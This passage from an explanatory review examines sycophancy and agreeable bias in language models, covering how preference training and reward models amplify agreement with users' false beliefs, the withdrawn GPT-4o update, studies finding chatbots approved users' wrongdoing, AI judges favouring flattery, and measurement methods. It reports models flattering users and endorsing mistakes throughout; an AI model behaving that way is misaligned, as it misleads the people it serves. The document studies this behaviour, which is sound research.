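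Wei and colleagues noted in passing that ChatGPT and Bard, the commercial chatbots of the time, showed little sycophancy in preliminary trials. The PaLM results show that sycophancy can start before preference training, but they are weak evidence of how sycophantic today's models are, because PaLM is long out of use.

Agreeable bias can start before any tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version by examining their attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The ten late heads with the strongest effect on sycophantic answers had nearly the same average effect in both models, 0.118 and 0.117. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

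The second contrast is partly a selection effect, since heads chosen for being strong in one model will usually look weaker in another. Across all the early heads, effects in the tuned model rose only 1.33 times as fast as those in the base model. Even so, instruction tuning seems to have strengthened mechanisms already present in the base model. That isn't surprising, since base models learn from text with many examples of people agreeing with each other.

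### From raters' choices to the model's answers

In preference training, people or models choose between answers, which adds another source of agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when those choices make a model more sycophantic. (Itai Shapira is the first author of this paper, and Eilam Shapira of the one on games.) They considered prompts in which the user has a false belief, and sorted responses into those that agree with it ($A = 1$) and those that correct it ($A = 0$).

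When raters compare two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, developers usually fit the reward model's scores $r$ on the assumption that the chance of $y$ winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. If one wins 60% of the time, its score must be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405.

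Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, don't tell the reward model whether agreement is better than correction. Only mixed pairs do, those with an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$. The authors therefore summarise the raters' bias as the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

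If the raters' choices fit the scoring formula, the reward gap is positive exactly when $B$ is positive. If the fit is only approximate, $B$ has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the errors.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing responses win most of the time, because it also depends on how decisively they win or lose. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win about 54% of mixed comparisons. But the nine contribute $0.9 \times 0.405 = 0.365$ to $B$ and the tenth contributes $0.1 \times (-4.595) = -0.460$, so $B$ is negative and the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

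Raters might prefer agreement because they find it kinder and more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions are a bigger problem when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, but they have not tested this. Including users from both sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias, since a rater who likes agreement will favour whichever side the user is on.

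In the last step, the model trains on these scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$ is the probability of a response before this training, $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Two symbols need care here. The starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ has normally been through imitation training already, so it isn't usually a base model. And a larger $\beta$ means a bigger change, whereas in the DPO formula a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its reference.

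The new rate of agreement is the average of $A e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{base}}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore increases when the agreeing responses that the model already produces tend to be the ones with a high value of $e^{\beta r}$, and decreases when the corrections do. Because every response is in one group or the other, the same change can be written with group averages. If $p$ is the share of responses that agreed at the start, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting responses, then

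$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 60% of its responses. Every agreeing response earns the same extra reward $d$, with $e^{\beta d} = 1.5$, and the responses are otherwise equally good. Then $m_1 = 1.5$ and $m_0 = 1$, so $Z = 0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.3$. The share of agreeing responses rises by $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 / 1.3 \approx 0.092$, from 60% to 69.2%. It is quicker to use the odds of agreement, which training multiplies by 1.5, from 1.5 to 2.25, and odds of 2.25 also correspond to a share of 69.2%.

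With $\beta = 1$, this example needs only a mild bias, because the reward model would learn an extra reward of 0.405 if raters picked the agreeing response in 60% of mixed comparisons.

Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the same bias matters more for some prompts than for others. If the model agreed in only 1% of its responses at the start, the same extra reward would raise that to about 1.5%. When a model rarely gives the wrong answer, training has few wrong answers to reinforce.

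For a small $\beta$, the change is roughly $\beta p (1-p)$ times the reward gap, so its direction depends on which kind of response earns more on average. Under stronger optimisation, rare responses with very high rewards can reverse it. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while nine out of ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. Corrections earn 0.5 on average, so the reward gap favours agreement. Starting from 60%, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises agreement to 60.9%, but training with $\beta = 1$ cuts it to 20.6%, because it greatly increases the share of corrections that earn 5. The gap in average rewards is therefore a reliable guide only to the effect of light training.

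The derivation assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, and real training has neither. Shapira and colleagues call the increase "amplification", but it happens within one stage of training. The derivation does not cover a model learning from its own output over several rounds.

### Testing the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a built-in mistake. In a typical prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

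For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses. The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the accuracy-focused ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

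On most prompts, then, these reward models favoured correcting the user. The team separated the two kinds of prompt and tried best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ selects more strongly for high rewards without any training. Sycophancy increased with $N$ on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The effect of optimising for people's preferences on a particular model's sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts and how large the gaps are on each kind.

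Part of this result is close to guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses. It is still informative, because the gaps came from responses written on instruction, while the selection used ordinary responses from a different model. The team also compared a published model before and after RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards. That is consistent with the theory, although we can't tell from one pair of models which part of the training was responsible.

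The instructions may also have affected the scores for reasons unrelated to agreement. Responses written to support someone's view probably sound more encouraging and confident than those written to correct them, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Some of the 30–40% may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging language. That would still be a concern for agreeable bias as a whole, because the same training would then produce a warmer model.

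Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change one quality of a response at a time. For sycophancy, they wrote 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote a response to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy. Both versions had been rewritten, so any general effect of rewriting was about equal in the two. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

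People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four open reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three general-purpose models used as judges, chose it about 75–85% of the time.

Although people and reward models preferred the sycophantic version at similar rates, the reward model and the human majority disagreed on about 41% of the pairs. A reward model may therefore have no overall slant towards sycophancy and still reward it on questions where most people prefer the other version. This matches what Shapira and colleagues found when they looked at prompts one by one.

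The human result casts some doubt on the idea that the bias starts with raters preferring agreement. If people are evenly split, a reward model that copied them perfectly would be unlikely to favour agreement overall. However, the two experiments used different kinds of response. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the sycophantic version praises the user's "insightful question" and gushes about exercise, but doesn't confirm anything false. People may be indifferent to gushing and still prefer to hear that they're right. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters were more likely to prefer responses matching a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

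Shapira and colleagues argue that rules or AI oversight could keep human raters' biases out of a model. Rules with a checkable answer might, but an AI judge that prefers sycophantic responses three times out of four would put a stronger bias into the preference data than people would. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 as a judge, so it is unknown whether the model, which chose many of the winners in Olmo 3's preference data, has the same preference.

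### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals in training.

According to the theory, changing the weights of the rewards could make training increase sycophancy. Suppose one reward favours correction, with a gap of −0.2, and a second, based on users' immediate reactions, favours agreement, with a gap of +0.6. If the second gets 10% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.12, and light training makes the model less sycophantic. At 25% the two cancel out, and at 40% the gap is +0.12. Because neither reward has changed, developers who test them separately might not notice anything wrong.

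These figures are invented, and OpenAI's account is a company's retrospective diagnosis of its own product. Shapira and colleagues point out that such reports don't separate the effect of a biased reward from the effect of optimising harder against it. The episode is still useful evidence that preference training can noticeably increase sycophancy in a widely used model outside the laboratory.

### Agreeable characters need a further step

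All the results on reward gaps concern a model that agrees with its user. When someone asks a model to write the scene with the kettle, the user offers no view to endorse, and the customer who accepts the rule is agreeing with another character. A reward model that scores agreement with users more highly might give the same score to a scene where the customer gives in and one where the customer storms out.

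The covariance formula holds for any feature of a response, so $A$ could equally be 1 when the customer accepts the refusal and 0 when the customer argues. Preference training would then make customers who accept refusals more common if reward models scored those scenes higher. That might happen if raters enjoy reading pleasant conversations, but it might not if they value realism and find the polite version dull. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues scored any scenes, but someone could use the same method to write 64 scenes of each kind and compare their rewards.

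A user simulator is a less clear case. The model writes only the user's messages, and the assistant's messages usually arrive where a user's would normally go. The model may therefore try to please the assistant as though it were a user, which is roughly what Naous and colleagues suspect of simulated users that accepted a change of subject. If so, the same simulator should give in less often when it reads the conversation as a transcript to continue. This explanation can't apply to dialogues in which one model writes both speakers in a single response, because the model receives no messages from another speaker.

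For those dialogues, the assistant-manner hypothesis remains the more natural explanation, and it predicts politeness and patience more clearly than agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change sycophantic agreement with hardly any effect on praise, so a model that has learned to endorse its users' mistakes won't necessarily write politer customers.

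## How the bias is measured

No single score measures agreeable bias, because politeness and agreement can vary separately. Researchers have measured it by counting pleasant words, testing whether models repeat a user's mistakes, comparing the objections of simulated and real users, and giving models personality questionnaires.

### Polite words and positive tone

The easiest way to measure the bias is to count words. Both τ-bench comparisons counted turns with at least one polite word. Sentiment tools rate how positive or negative a whole text sounds, and the crudest ones add a point for each word on a positive list and subtract one for each word on a negative list.

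Suppose the clerk in the kettle scene says, "Thank you for coming in! I'd love to help, but sadly I can't take it back. Have a lovely day!" If "thank", "love" and "lovely" count as positive words and "sadly" counts as negative, this refusal scores +2. A customer who gives in by saying "I know it's late" scores 0. Better tools consider context, but they still rate how pleasant a text sounds.

Some word counts even correlate negatively with the trait they are meant to measure. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 answers from 25 models and counted phrases typical of refusals. Human raters tended to judge the models that used more of these phrases as less cautious (r = −0.42), so Contreras did not interpret the count. A count of disclaimers did better, correlating with human ratings of wordiness at r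 = 0.41. Researchers therefore need to check each word list against human judgement before relying on it.

A tone score should also be compared with human text from the same situation, because a birthday message should be more cheerful than a complaint. Even a model whose average tone matched people's could be cheerful at the wrong moments. To study this, Almajed and ALdayel (2026), in *Incongruent Positivity*, compared a human reply to each of 745 Reddit posts with a reply by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Some of the posts were about grief and stress, and others asked for everyday advice.

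Annotators looked for three faults. A dismissive reply brushes the person's feelings aside, a minimising one plays the problem down with generic advice, and an unrealistic one promises too much. For example, "Believe in yourself and everything will work out" is an unrealistic reply to a student who feels hopeless after failing a test three times, although a sentiment tool would probably rate it highly.

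In the serious cases, 15.4% of the model's replies were dismissive, compared with 7.0% of the human ones. In the milder cases, people minimised the problem more often than the model did, in 56.8% of replies compared with 19.4%. The results for the serious cases are also less reliable because the annotators often disagreed about them, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.31, compared with 0.88 for the milder cases. The study is better evidence that positive replies can be wrong for the situation than that models in general make this mistake more often than people do.

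### Adding a wrong opinion to the question

To measure sycophancy on factual questions, researchers can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer $w$ that the user claims to believe. The measure is the difference between two rates:

$$S = P(\text{model answers } w \mid \text{user suggests } w) - P(\text{model answers } w \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer $w$ to 24 of 200 questions when the prompt is neutral and to 60 when the user suggests it. The rates are 12% and 30%, so the difference, $S$, is 18 percentage points. Without the neutral prompt for comparison, all 60 answers would look sycophantic, including those the model would have given anyway.

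The method also works on questions with no correct answer. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had models answer moral dilemmas, then repeated each dilemma with a user's opinion that conflicted with the model's first answer, and counted how often the model switched. But models can also switch by chance, since most choose their words partly at random. A model that picked between two options with equal probability would seem to conform half the time. Repeating the dilemma without the opinion would reveal this, because such a model would switch just as often.

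A test for agreeable bias needs a neutral prompt, even if it compares responses to two opposite opinions. In an informal test in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, ChatGPT partly agreed that social media had made people happier and, in a new conversation, broadly agreed that it had made them lonelier. These answers alone don't show whether ChatGPT leaned towards the user both times or agreed more with the second claim because it was better supported.

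All these tests compare the model's answers with its own neutral answers, so measuring agreeable bias also requires people's answers to the same questions. If people's answers moved by 10 points when someone suggested $w$, a model with $S = 18$ would have an agreeable bias of 8 points on these questions.

In a *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues compared the responses of 11 models with those of people. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. This is a relative difference, so if people approved in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have approved in about 60. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. That figure can't be compared with an ordinary human rate, because the researchers chose the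 posts for their unfavourable verdicts. A forum devoted to judging strangers may also be harsher than a friend would be.

The team then had people discuss conflicts with a chatbot. A single sycophantic exchange made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. One of the researchers says in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) that delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference. What affected these participants was therefore whether the chatbot approved of their behaviour, which a tone score would have missed.

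### Figures for current models

Developers publish sycophancy figures for newer models, but these are hard to compare. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, so the overall figure depends heavily on what people ask about. Comparing Claude with human advisers would also require a sycophancy rate for the advisers.

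OpenAI claims that GPT-5 gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier versions, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. This is a relative figure, so it could describe a fall from 30% to under 10% or from 3% to under 1%. The same article mentions that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusional thinking or dependence. A model could avoid both of these related harms and still endorse ordinary mistakes.

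Another independent comparison, by researchers at Stanford University, found that language models' tendency to agree with users had grown stronger over the years, according to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. It was one of three known weaknesses that had grown stronger, while nearly half of those tested had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, since one company's models can improve while the bias grows across models in general.

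Some developers summarise behaviour more broadly in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. An overall result like this covers many behaviours, so it can improve even if sycophancy does not fall.

The method also relies heavily on language models to run and assess the tests. When Anthropic audited OpenAI's models in 2025, a Claude-based agent produced thousands of simulated interactions, and staff assessed them with the help of Claude's summaries. The results of such an audit depend on whether the simulated user behaves like a real one, especially whether it objects when a real user would.

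### When simulated users object

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested this with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. In each conversation, the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion that the user had stated as their own. Huang had a simulator write the user's next message from the conversation up to that point, then compared it with the real one.

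Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each message pushed back, without being told who had written it. Pushback included doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said, or insisting on the original position. For real and simulated users separately, Huang calculated how much pushback depended on the assistant's stance, then took the difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement})$$

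$$D = \Delta_{\mathrm{sim}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{real}}$$

The stance gap, $D$, is negative when a simulator's objections depend less on being challenged than real users' do. A simulator that objected ten points more often than people in both situations would have a stance gap of zero, because the constant excess cancels out.

Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{real}}$ is 0.12. Huang's main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so its $\Delta$ is 0 and its stance gap is −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.08). A count of objections alone would make Luna seem less agreeable than real users and would not show that being contradicted had no effect on how often it objected.

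The objections of Luna, a user simulator, depended more on whether the assistant was right than real users' objections did. After the assistant endorsed an opinion, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time when a judge considered the opinion correct and 58.1% of the time when the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. Such a simulator mainly challenges an assistant's mistakes, while a real user may also press it to abandon a correct answer.

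In 21.2% of cases, Luna responded to a challenge by saying that the assistant had misunderstood the request, compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang did not count these messages as pushback, but about half of those examined restated the same demand. The size of Luna's shortfall depends on how researchers separate objections from clarifications. Counting 30% to 50% of the messages as pushback reduces the stance gap to between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them makes it slightly positive, at +0.03.

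Other simulators came closer to real users in how they reacted to a challenge, though usually not in how often they objected.

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap $D$ | Average pushback compared with people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 | +12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 | +15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 | +26.1 |
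| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 | +18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 | −5.0 |

Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations, so the figures for those models are less certain. Sonnet and Opus clearly reacted more to the assistant's stance than Luna did, but the data couldn't distinguish Haiku from either Luna or real users. Changing the prompt restored much of Luna's missing reaction, so the stance gap depends on both the simulator and its instructions.

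Four of the five simulators objected more often than real users. This seems to conflict with the patient customers in τ-bench, but those customers had an errand to finish, while these users had stated an opinion and the assistant had taken a clear position on it. Real users can also disagree by leaving, and the main comparison omitted those who did. When Huang included them in a sample of 300 conversations, Luna's stance gap widened to −0.17.

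The two sets of conversations may also have differed in ways that affected pushback, because Huang used different procedures to find challenges and endorsements. In the largest batch found with a single procedure, the gap was −0.08. The judge adds further doubt, because it detected only about 45% of the disagreements in a public collection. If it misses the same share of objections by real and simulated users, the measured gap will be too small but have the right sign. If it misses more of the real ones, perhaps because people object more tersely, the sign could be wrong too. A Claude Opus 5.5 judge gave a negative gap on 100 conversations, but a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge gave +0.02.

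### What models report about themselves

Personality questionnaires are easier to run than any of these tests. The usual one measures the "Big Five" traits, which include agreeableness. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 both average 4.27 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.66 for people. If these scores are taken at face value, both models are about 0.85 standard deviations more agreeable than the average person.

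Some of that difference may come from answering a questionnaire. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha describe giving models a personality survey one question at a time, in groups of 20, or all at once. When the models were given 20 questions together, their answers moved towards what people find desirable, including higher agreeableness. Telling a model that it was taking a personality test had the same effect from the start. Rewording or reordering the questions didn't reduce the effect, and reversing the scale reduced it only a little.

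The answers also predict behaviour poorly. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models described themselves as more agreeable than base models did, by about half a standard deviation. But when they compared tuned models' self-reported traits with the models' behaviour in several tasks, only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, which is close to chance. Telling a model to be an agreeable person greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but had little or inconsistent effect on its sycophancy.

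The Big Five may be too general to predict behaviour in a specific task, since broad traits predict particular actions only weakly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific kind of task. Stated intention and behaviour correlated at 0.47 when the questions and the sycophancy test were in the same conversation, and at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations.

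The models' stated intentions were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy under otherwise identical settings was not (−0.02). This is most likely because a questionnaire earlier in the conversation influences what the model does next, much as an instruction would. Giving a model a questionnaire just before a behavioural test could therefore spoil the test.

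These correlations compare each model with itself under different settings, so they don't show whether questionnaire scores can distinguish more agreeable models from less agreeable ones. Contreras tested this on 25 models, using a 300-item questionnaire written for language models that covered behaviors such as sycophantic agreement and unnecessary refusals. Separately, 151 people rated samples of the models' actual answers. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09.

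Questionnaire scores for deference, which covered staying within the request and withholding judgement, had a correlation of −0.10 with human ratings. The ratings were noisy, so even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.55. But −0.10 is far below that limit, and the correlation for caution, which people rated more consistently, was similar, at −0.14.

### Judges that share the bias

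Models also rated the answers in Contreras's study, and their ratings agreed moderately with people's (average correlation 0.51). However, the models' wordiness ratings depended more on length, correlating with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

A subtler problem appeared with responsiveness, which roughly means being an engaged and adaptable assistant. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain this. The models may share an idea of a good assistant that people don't entirely share. The evidence is only suggestive, since the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.042$) and Contreras didn't correct for multiple tests.

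If judges share such an idea, adding more of them won't reveal the problem, because they will agree with each other. This matters particularly for agreeable bias because the general-purpose judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred sycophantic responses far more often than people did. They might therefore not penalize a model for becoming more sycophantic.

### Checks for a study over several rounds

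A study of repeated training has to detect small changes between models, and several things other than agreeableness can cause them. The judge should be the same version in every round and should not come from the series of models under test, because otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the models. Huang could not pin the model versions in the stance gap study, and two batches from the same simulator gave noticeably different results.

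Using the same judge in every round cancels out only errors that stay constant. If the judge scores longer replies as warmer and replies grow longer each round, its warmth scores will rise even if people notice no increase in warmth. Human ratings of a sample from the first and last rounds can test for this if the raters don't know which round each text comes from. One or two ratings per model won't be enough, because raters often disagree. In Contreras's study, half the models had at least 37 ratings each.

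Repeated training can also make the dialogues incoherent, so the study needs to score each one for coherence. Suppose the customer argues in 40 of 100 dialogues in the first round. Several rounds later, 30 dialogues are nonsense and the customer argues in 28 of the other 70. The customer now argues in 12 fewer dialogues, but still in 40% of the coherent ones, so the customers have not become more agreeable.

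Training also involves chance, for example in the texts a model generates and the order in which the next model sees them. Researchers control this with a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and should repeat the whole series with several seeds. Generating more dialogues from one series doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds. With ten thousand dialogues, researchers might measure very precisely a four-point increase in politeness from the first model to the fifth, but if other seeds gave changes between −5 and +6 points, the increase could be due to chance.

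Researchers need to compare the model from each round with the first model as well as with people. Suppose people use a polite word in 15% of their turns, the first model in 49% and the fourth in 42%. The fourth model's rate is still 27 percentage points above people's, but the bias has shrunk since the first model. If the second model's rate was 38% and the researchers started measuring there, they would see a rise from 38% to 42% and report amplification.

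## What repeated generation does without retraining

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same while it writes, but its input changes. In a simulated dialogue, the model reads the earlier lines before it writes the next one. If a clerk thanks a customer for coming in, the customer's reply is more likely to be polite. A small agreeable bias in each line can therefore become a large one by the end of the conversation. The same can happen when a model rewrites a text and then rewrites the result.

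Repeated generation doesn't change the model, so it isn't amplification in the sense used for training. Given a fresh prompt, the model starts with the same bias as before. But if developers train the next model on the late turns of a conversation, or on the last text in a chain of rewrites, it may learn from text that is more biased than the first output.

### Two model-written speakers in one conversation

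In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had pairs of models talk to each other, with one playing a client who had a problem and the other a responder. The client's persona covered age, job, city, emotional state, and habits such as politeness and assertiveness. They tested all nine pairings of GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus for drift, in which the client moves away from its persona, and echoing, in which a speaker takes over its partner's role.

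To measure drift, they asked the client three questions before the conversation and again at intervals during it: what values guided its decisions, how it coped with stress, and what motivated it at this stage of life. A separate copy with the same persona and history gave the answers, so the questions never entered the conversation. Another model turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift at turn $t$ was then

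$$\mathrm{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos(e_0, e_t)$$

where $e_0$ is the vector for the answer before the conversation and $e_t$ the vector for the answer at turn $t$. The score is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and rises as they diverge.

In conversations between two copies of GPT-4o mini, drift increased gradually over the turns. This doesn't show that the client became more agreeable, because a client who cheers up can receive the same drift score as one who gets angry. Some drift is also reasonable, since a person who has just had good advice might describe coping with stress differently.

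Echoing is easier to connect with agreeable bias. In one conversation, the client began by saying that financial planning was overwhelming, and the responder suggested starting with goals and monthly savings. The client answered, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten messages later, the client told the responder "You've got this" and offered to be there if it needed to talk, and the responder thanked the client. The client had ended up sounding like an assistant. Luo and Laban had instructed only the responder not to sound overly supportive.

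Two annotators counted a conversation as echoing if at least one message suited the partner's role better than the speaker's. With the usual chat labels in the history, they found echoing in 9% of conversations between a Qwen-Plus client and a GPT-4o mini responder, and in 82% of those between two copies of GPT-4o mini. Luo and Laban then relabelled the history given to each model, marking its own lines "self" and the other speaker's "partner". The annotators found no echoing in any pairing after this change. An automatic judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the annotators' result may depend on how strictly one reads the definition.

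The high rates alone don't show that echoing makes further echoing more likely. If a client wrote ten messages and each had an independent 10% chance of slipping out of role, about 65% of conversations ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) would still count as echoing.

Luo and Laban propose three causes, which they haven't tested separately. The first is unclear role labels. Chat models learn from transcripts in which one label marks the user's messages and another the assistant's. When two models share one labelled history, the labels can't be correct for both, and the client may treat the responder's advice as its own earlier messages and keep giving advice. The second is that a model tuned to act as an assistant keeps doing so when it plays the client. The third is feedback through the shared history, where one piece of advice from the client makes further advice from it fit the conversation for both models.

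The relabelling experiment changed only the labels, so its most direct evidence is about their effect. The result also makes it more plausible that simulated users accept a change of subject partly because the assistant's messages appear where a user's messages normally would, although Luo and Laban counted role slips, not concessions.

Training could still matter. All three models were tuned to follow instructions, and the labels may cause trouble only because that tuning taught the models what an assistant does after a user's message. Echoing also depended on the client model. With GPT-4o mini as the responder, it fell from 82% to 12% when DeepSeek replaced GPT-4o mini as the client. Replacing the client's first slip with an in-character line could test the feedback explanation by showing whether later slips became rarer.

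### A telephone game for models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts repeatedly through language models. They began with 20 texts written by people (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments). A model received a text and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received only the result, with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps.

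The team used GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They ran every combination five times, producing 1,800 chains. Programs scored each text for toxicity (0 to 1), positivity (−1 to 1), difficulty and length. The positivity score came from a word-list tool with added rules, so it measures tone rather than agreement.

One starting text was a furious comment to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. The writer called him "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical" and said he was no friend. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased the comment 50 times in succession, the writer was still ending the friendship, but in a measured tone. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, the comment had become a reflection on authentic relationships, and when the task was to continue the text, it had become a eulogy in which the writer promised to carry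 on a dead friend's "legacy of kindness and love".

### Where a chain comes to rest

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the score at the end of a chain from the score of the original text:

$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}$$

The slope $s$ indicates how much of the initial difference in score between two texts remains at the end. If two texts begin one point apart and $s$ is 0.4, the line predicts that they will end 0.4 points apart. If $s$ is 0, the final score doesn't depend on the initial one.

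The final text could serve as the start of another chain, and the line would predict that chain's result too. A score that no longer changes must satisfy $x = I + s\,x$, which gives the resting point

$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

After $k$ chains, the predicted score is $x^* + s^k(x_0 - x^*)$, where $x_0$ is the score of the original text. If $s$ is between −1 and 1, the distance to the resting point $x^*$ shrinks towards zero. Perez and colleagues call $1-s$ the strength of the pull, and when $s$ is positive, it is the share of the distance that one chain covers.

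If $I = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$ for positivity, the resting point is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and the strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 should reach $0.3 + 0.4 \times (-0.6) = 0.06$ after one chain, 0.324 after two and about 0.43 after three. A very cheerful text that starts at 0.9 should fall to 0.66 and then 0.564. Repetition can therefore make a text less positive even when the resting point is well above zero.

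Each application of the line represents a chain of 50 steps, so the score of 0.43 is a prediction for step 150, but the team's chains stopped at step 50. Extending the prediction past that point assumes that model text with a score of 0.06 would change as human text with that score would. A model might instead pull human writing towards its own style in the first few steps and then copy the result almost unchanged. The first 50 steps would produce the same line, but the text would then stay at 0.06. As a check, Perez and colleagues fitted lines to the first ten steps alone and compared the predictions with the scores at step 50. The scores had moved in the predicted directions, though the team judged this by eye.

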